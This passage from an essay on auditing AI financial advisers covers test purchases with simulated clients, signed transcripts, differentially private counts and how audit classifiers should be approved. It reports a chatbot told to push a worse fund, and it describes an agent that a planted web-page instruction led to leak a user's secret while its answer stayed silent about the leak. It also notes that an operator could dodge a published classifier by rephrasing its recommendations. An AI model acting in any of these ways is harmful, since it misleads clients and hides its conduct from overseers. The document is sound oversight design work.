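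In one experiment, people followed such advice. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest made no difference. If that result holds elsewhere, a disclosure notice would not adequately replace an audit.

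About 1,000 test purchases would expose the savings adviser that steers everyone. For the subtler one, the auditor could pose as clients who compare fees in 300 questions and as clients who don't in another 300. The expected difference between 20% and 30% would be almost three times the usual chance variation. Testing each further guess about whom the adviser targets would take another 600 purchases, so 20 guesses would take 12,000. One or two of those comparisons might look suspicious by chance, so the auditor would need to repeat any that stood out.

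Simple scripts also imitate clients poorly. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes scripted test accounts as predictable and limited in variety, and proposes AI agents with detailed personas instead. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used this approach in mental health, where simulated vulnerable users held conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots. An agent can follow up and object as a client would, but someone still has to decide which kinds of people it should play.

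### Signed transcripts

A client who receives bad advice can take a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to fake. Message franking, a technique from encrypted messaging, partly solves this problem by letting a recipient prove a message's contents to the platform. The sender's app attaches a commitment, which is a fingerprint computed from the message and a secret random number. The platform cannot read the message, but it signs the commitment before passing both on. The recipient's app decrypts the message and the random number and checks that they match the commitment. To report abuse, the recipient sends the platform the message, the number and the signature, and the platform can confirm that they belong together.

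*Outside Looking In* (2022) gives Facebook's Secret Conversations as a working example of franking, and argues that franking does not break the encryption because a participant chooses to reveal the message. Franking is hard to implement correctly, and *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation in encrypted systems, describes an attack that made reports of abusive attachments fail.

An advisory service could adapt the idea as follows:

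1. The enclave creates a signing key that never leaves it, and its attestation covers the matching public key.
2. After each answer, the enclave signs a record containing commitments to the question and the answer, fingerprints of the model and the system prompt, the date, and a link to the previous record in the session.
3. It sends the record to the client's device and keeps no copy.
4. If the client complains, a regulator recomputes the commitment from the answer and checks the signature against the attestation.

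This would add a signature on the wording itself, which WhatsApp's exportable report lacks. Schnabl and colleagues describe a similar design, in which each answer can carry a statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. They suggest that a client could show this statement to a regulator to prove that an audit had missed something.

The links between records stop a client from misleading the regulator by leaving things out. If someone asked the savings adviser for an example of terrible advice and then showed only the reply, the regulator would see that an earlier message was missing. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) extends franking from single messages to conversations between people. Separate commitments for each message would also let an honest client reveal a recommendation and keep a diagnosis hidden, as long as the gap was visible.

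The enclave could give clients a similar record of what it sends to others. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes the exact content, recipient and reason of every disclosure to a tamper-evident log before any data leaves. In a demonstration, a user told an AI agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. A malicious instruction on the café's web page made the agent send the secret elsewhere, but its answer mentioned only the opening hours. The log showed the user that the agent had disclosed the secret. Logging added 0.44% to the time the agent took on a standard set of tasks, so the delay is unlikely to be a reason for refusing to sign answers.

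A signed transcript could help prosecutors prove what a defendant like Bradley Heppner had asked. *Outside Looking In* notes that message franking similarly removes a participant's ability to deny what they said. The client can delete the transcript, unless a duty to preserve evidence forbids it. If the client has the only copy, at least no one can obtain it from the operator.

A client must suspect the advice before showing it to anyone, and the savings adviser's clients have no reason to suspect it. A signed transcript would prove that the adviser recommended a suitable fund and described it truthfully. A consumer group could collect 1,000 signed transcripts and count the recommendations. The signatures would show that the transcripts were genuine, but the clients who volunteered them might not be typical.

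Jiang and colleagues suggest that a browser extension on the client's side could scan replies for manipulation. In their tests, however, detectors trained on openly pursued goals could hardly tell whether an operator was behind a push when the assistant had been told to hide the goal. The signed record would help here because it contains the fingerprint of the system prompt. A court could order the operator to produce the matching prompt, which would contain the sentence about the owner's fund.

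### Noisy statistics

An overseer needs totals from real conversations to find a bias that no client suspects. A classifier inside the enclave could examine the answers and count the conversations it flags, and only the count would leave. An exact count can still expose someone. If the total is 2,000 with one client's conversations and 1,993 without them, anyone who knows both numbers learns that seven of that client's conversations were flagged. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the count. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing any one client can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, about 2.7 when ε is 1.

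Suppose that a service counts at most 100 conversations per client and sets ε at 1. One client can then change the count by at most 100. A standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, whose scale *b* is that maximum change divided by ε:

*b* = 100 / 1 = 100

The chance that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is e^(−*t*/*b*), which equals 5% when *t* is 100 × ln 20, or about 300. If the classifier flags 2,000 conversations in a million, the published number has a 95% chance of falling between 1,700 and 2,300. The overseer learns that the classifier flagged about 0.2% of conversations, but almost nothing about any one client.

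This would easily expose the savings adviser. In 100,000 conversations about choosing a fund, an even-handed adviser would recommend the owner's fund about 20,000 times, the adviser that steers everyone about 30,000 times, and the subtler one about 21,000 times. Noise of 300 and chance variation would not hide even the smallest of these differences. Separate counts for clients who compare fees and clients who don't would need no extra noise, because each conversation belongs to only one group. An auditor could use these counts to decide which clients to imitate in test purchases.

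The method would miss a fault aimed at a few people. If the adviser steered only a group that accounted for 500 conversations, it would recommend the fund about 150 times instead of 100, and noise of up to 300 would hide the difference. An operator could reduce the noise by counting fewer conversations per client, but because the method has to obscure what happens to one person, it also obscures what happens to very small groups.

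Each question about the same conversations also uses up some of the privacy protection, so overseers would have to choose their questions carefully. If they want 20 separate counts and the total ε must stay at 1, each count gets an ε of 0.05, and the noise grows to about 6,000.

Google researchers have built working versions of much of this. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) combines a language model, differentially private totals and enclaves. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) produces summaries of chatbot use with a formal privacy guarantee and compares them with those of a system modelled on Anthropic's Clio, which has no such guarantee. Both projects mainly concern how people use AI, but the same techniques could count features of the AI's answers.

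To limit each client to 100 conversations, the enclave must be able to tell which conversations belong together. A service like Incognito Chat, where requests arrive without a name, would need an extra step to do this. Each phone could receive 100 anonymous tokens a month and use one per counted conversation. The tokens would also make it harder for the operator to dilute the rate by holding thousands of flawless conversations with its own adviser. The noise must be generated inside the enclave, because an operator that knew the random number could subtract it.

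### Classifier error, and who approves the classifier

The classifier's mistakes can easily affect the estimate more than the noise does. Suppose that 1,000 of the million conversations contain bad advice, and that the classifier catches 900 and wrongly flags 0.11% of the others, producing about 2,000 flags. An overseer who knew both error rates could work back to the true number, as in the earlier grading example. But if the overseer assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.06% or 0.16%, the estimate would be about 1,550 or 450 bad conversations instead of 1,000. The noise would shift the estimate by only about 330.

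People would have to check about 17,000 harmless conversations by hand to measure the false-alarm rate that precisely. On a sealed service, those conversations would have to be donated or artificial, and the classifier might make different mistakes on the ones that stay sealed.

Existing detectors of manipulation are much less accurate than the one in this example. The best one Jiang and colleagues tested was right 83% of the time on a set split evenly between exploitative and ordinary sales pushes. A detector that wrongly flagged even 10% of harmless answers would produce about 100,000 false flags in a million conversations. On replies from the open-weight models, the tested detector missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative pushes aimed at vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% of those in the control messages. It was also less reliable on kinds of vulnerability absent from its training.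 A published count could therefore understate the problem among the people it harms most.

Counts of plain facts are more reliable than counts of judgements. A program can recognise the name of the owner's fund almost without error, but even people find it hard to decide whether an answer exploited someone's grief. For the savings adviser, the overseer could count how often it recommends each fund and let experts outside the enclave judge what rate is fair. The overseer would still need a classifier to sort clients into groups, unless clients stated the relevant facts directly.

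The operator should not choose the classifier alone, because it could leave out its own fund. Nor should the overseer, because a government in that role might replace a question about funds with one about how many clients had asked how to leave the country. Differential privacy would not prevent this, since it protects individuals and not the total. The classifier should therefore need approval from both the overseer, who knows which faults matter, and an independent reviewer acting for the clients, who can reject questions that serve some other purpose. Clients' devices could then refuse to connect unless the enclave ran the approved version.

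Publishing the classifier would let clients see what it counts, but it would also let the operator work around it. If the classifier searched for the fund's name, the adviser could recommend "the fund on your bank's home page" instead. Keeping the classifier secret would make evasion harder, but clients would have to trust the reviewers' description of it. One compromise is to publish what each classifier counts and let only the reviewers read the code. The reviewers would need to retest each classifier whenever the operator changed the model or the system prompt, because a new way of phrasing recommendations could lower the count without making the advice fairer.
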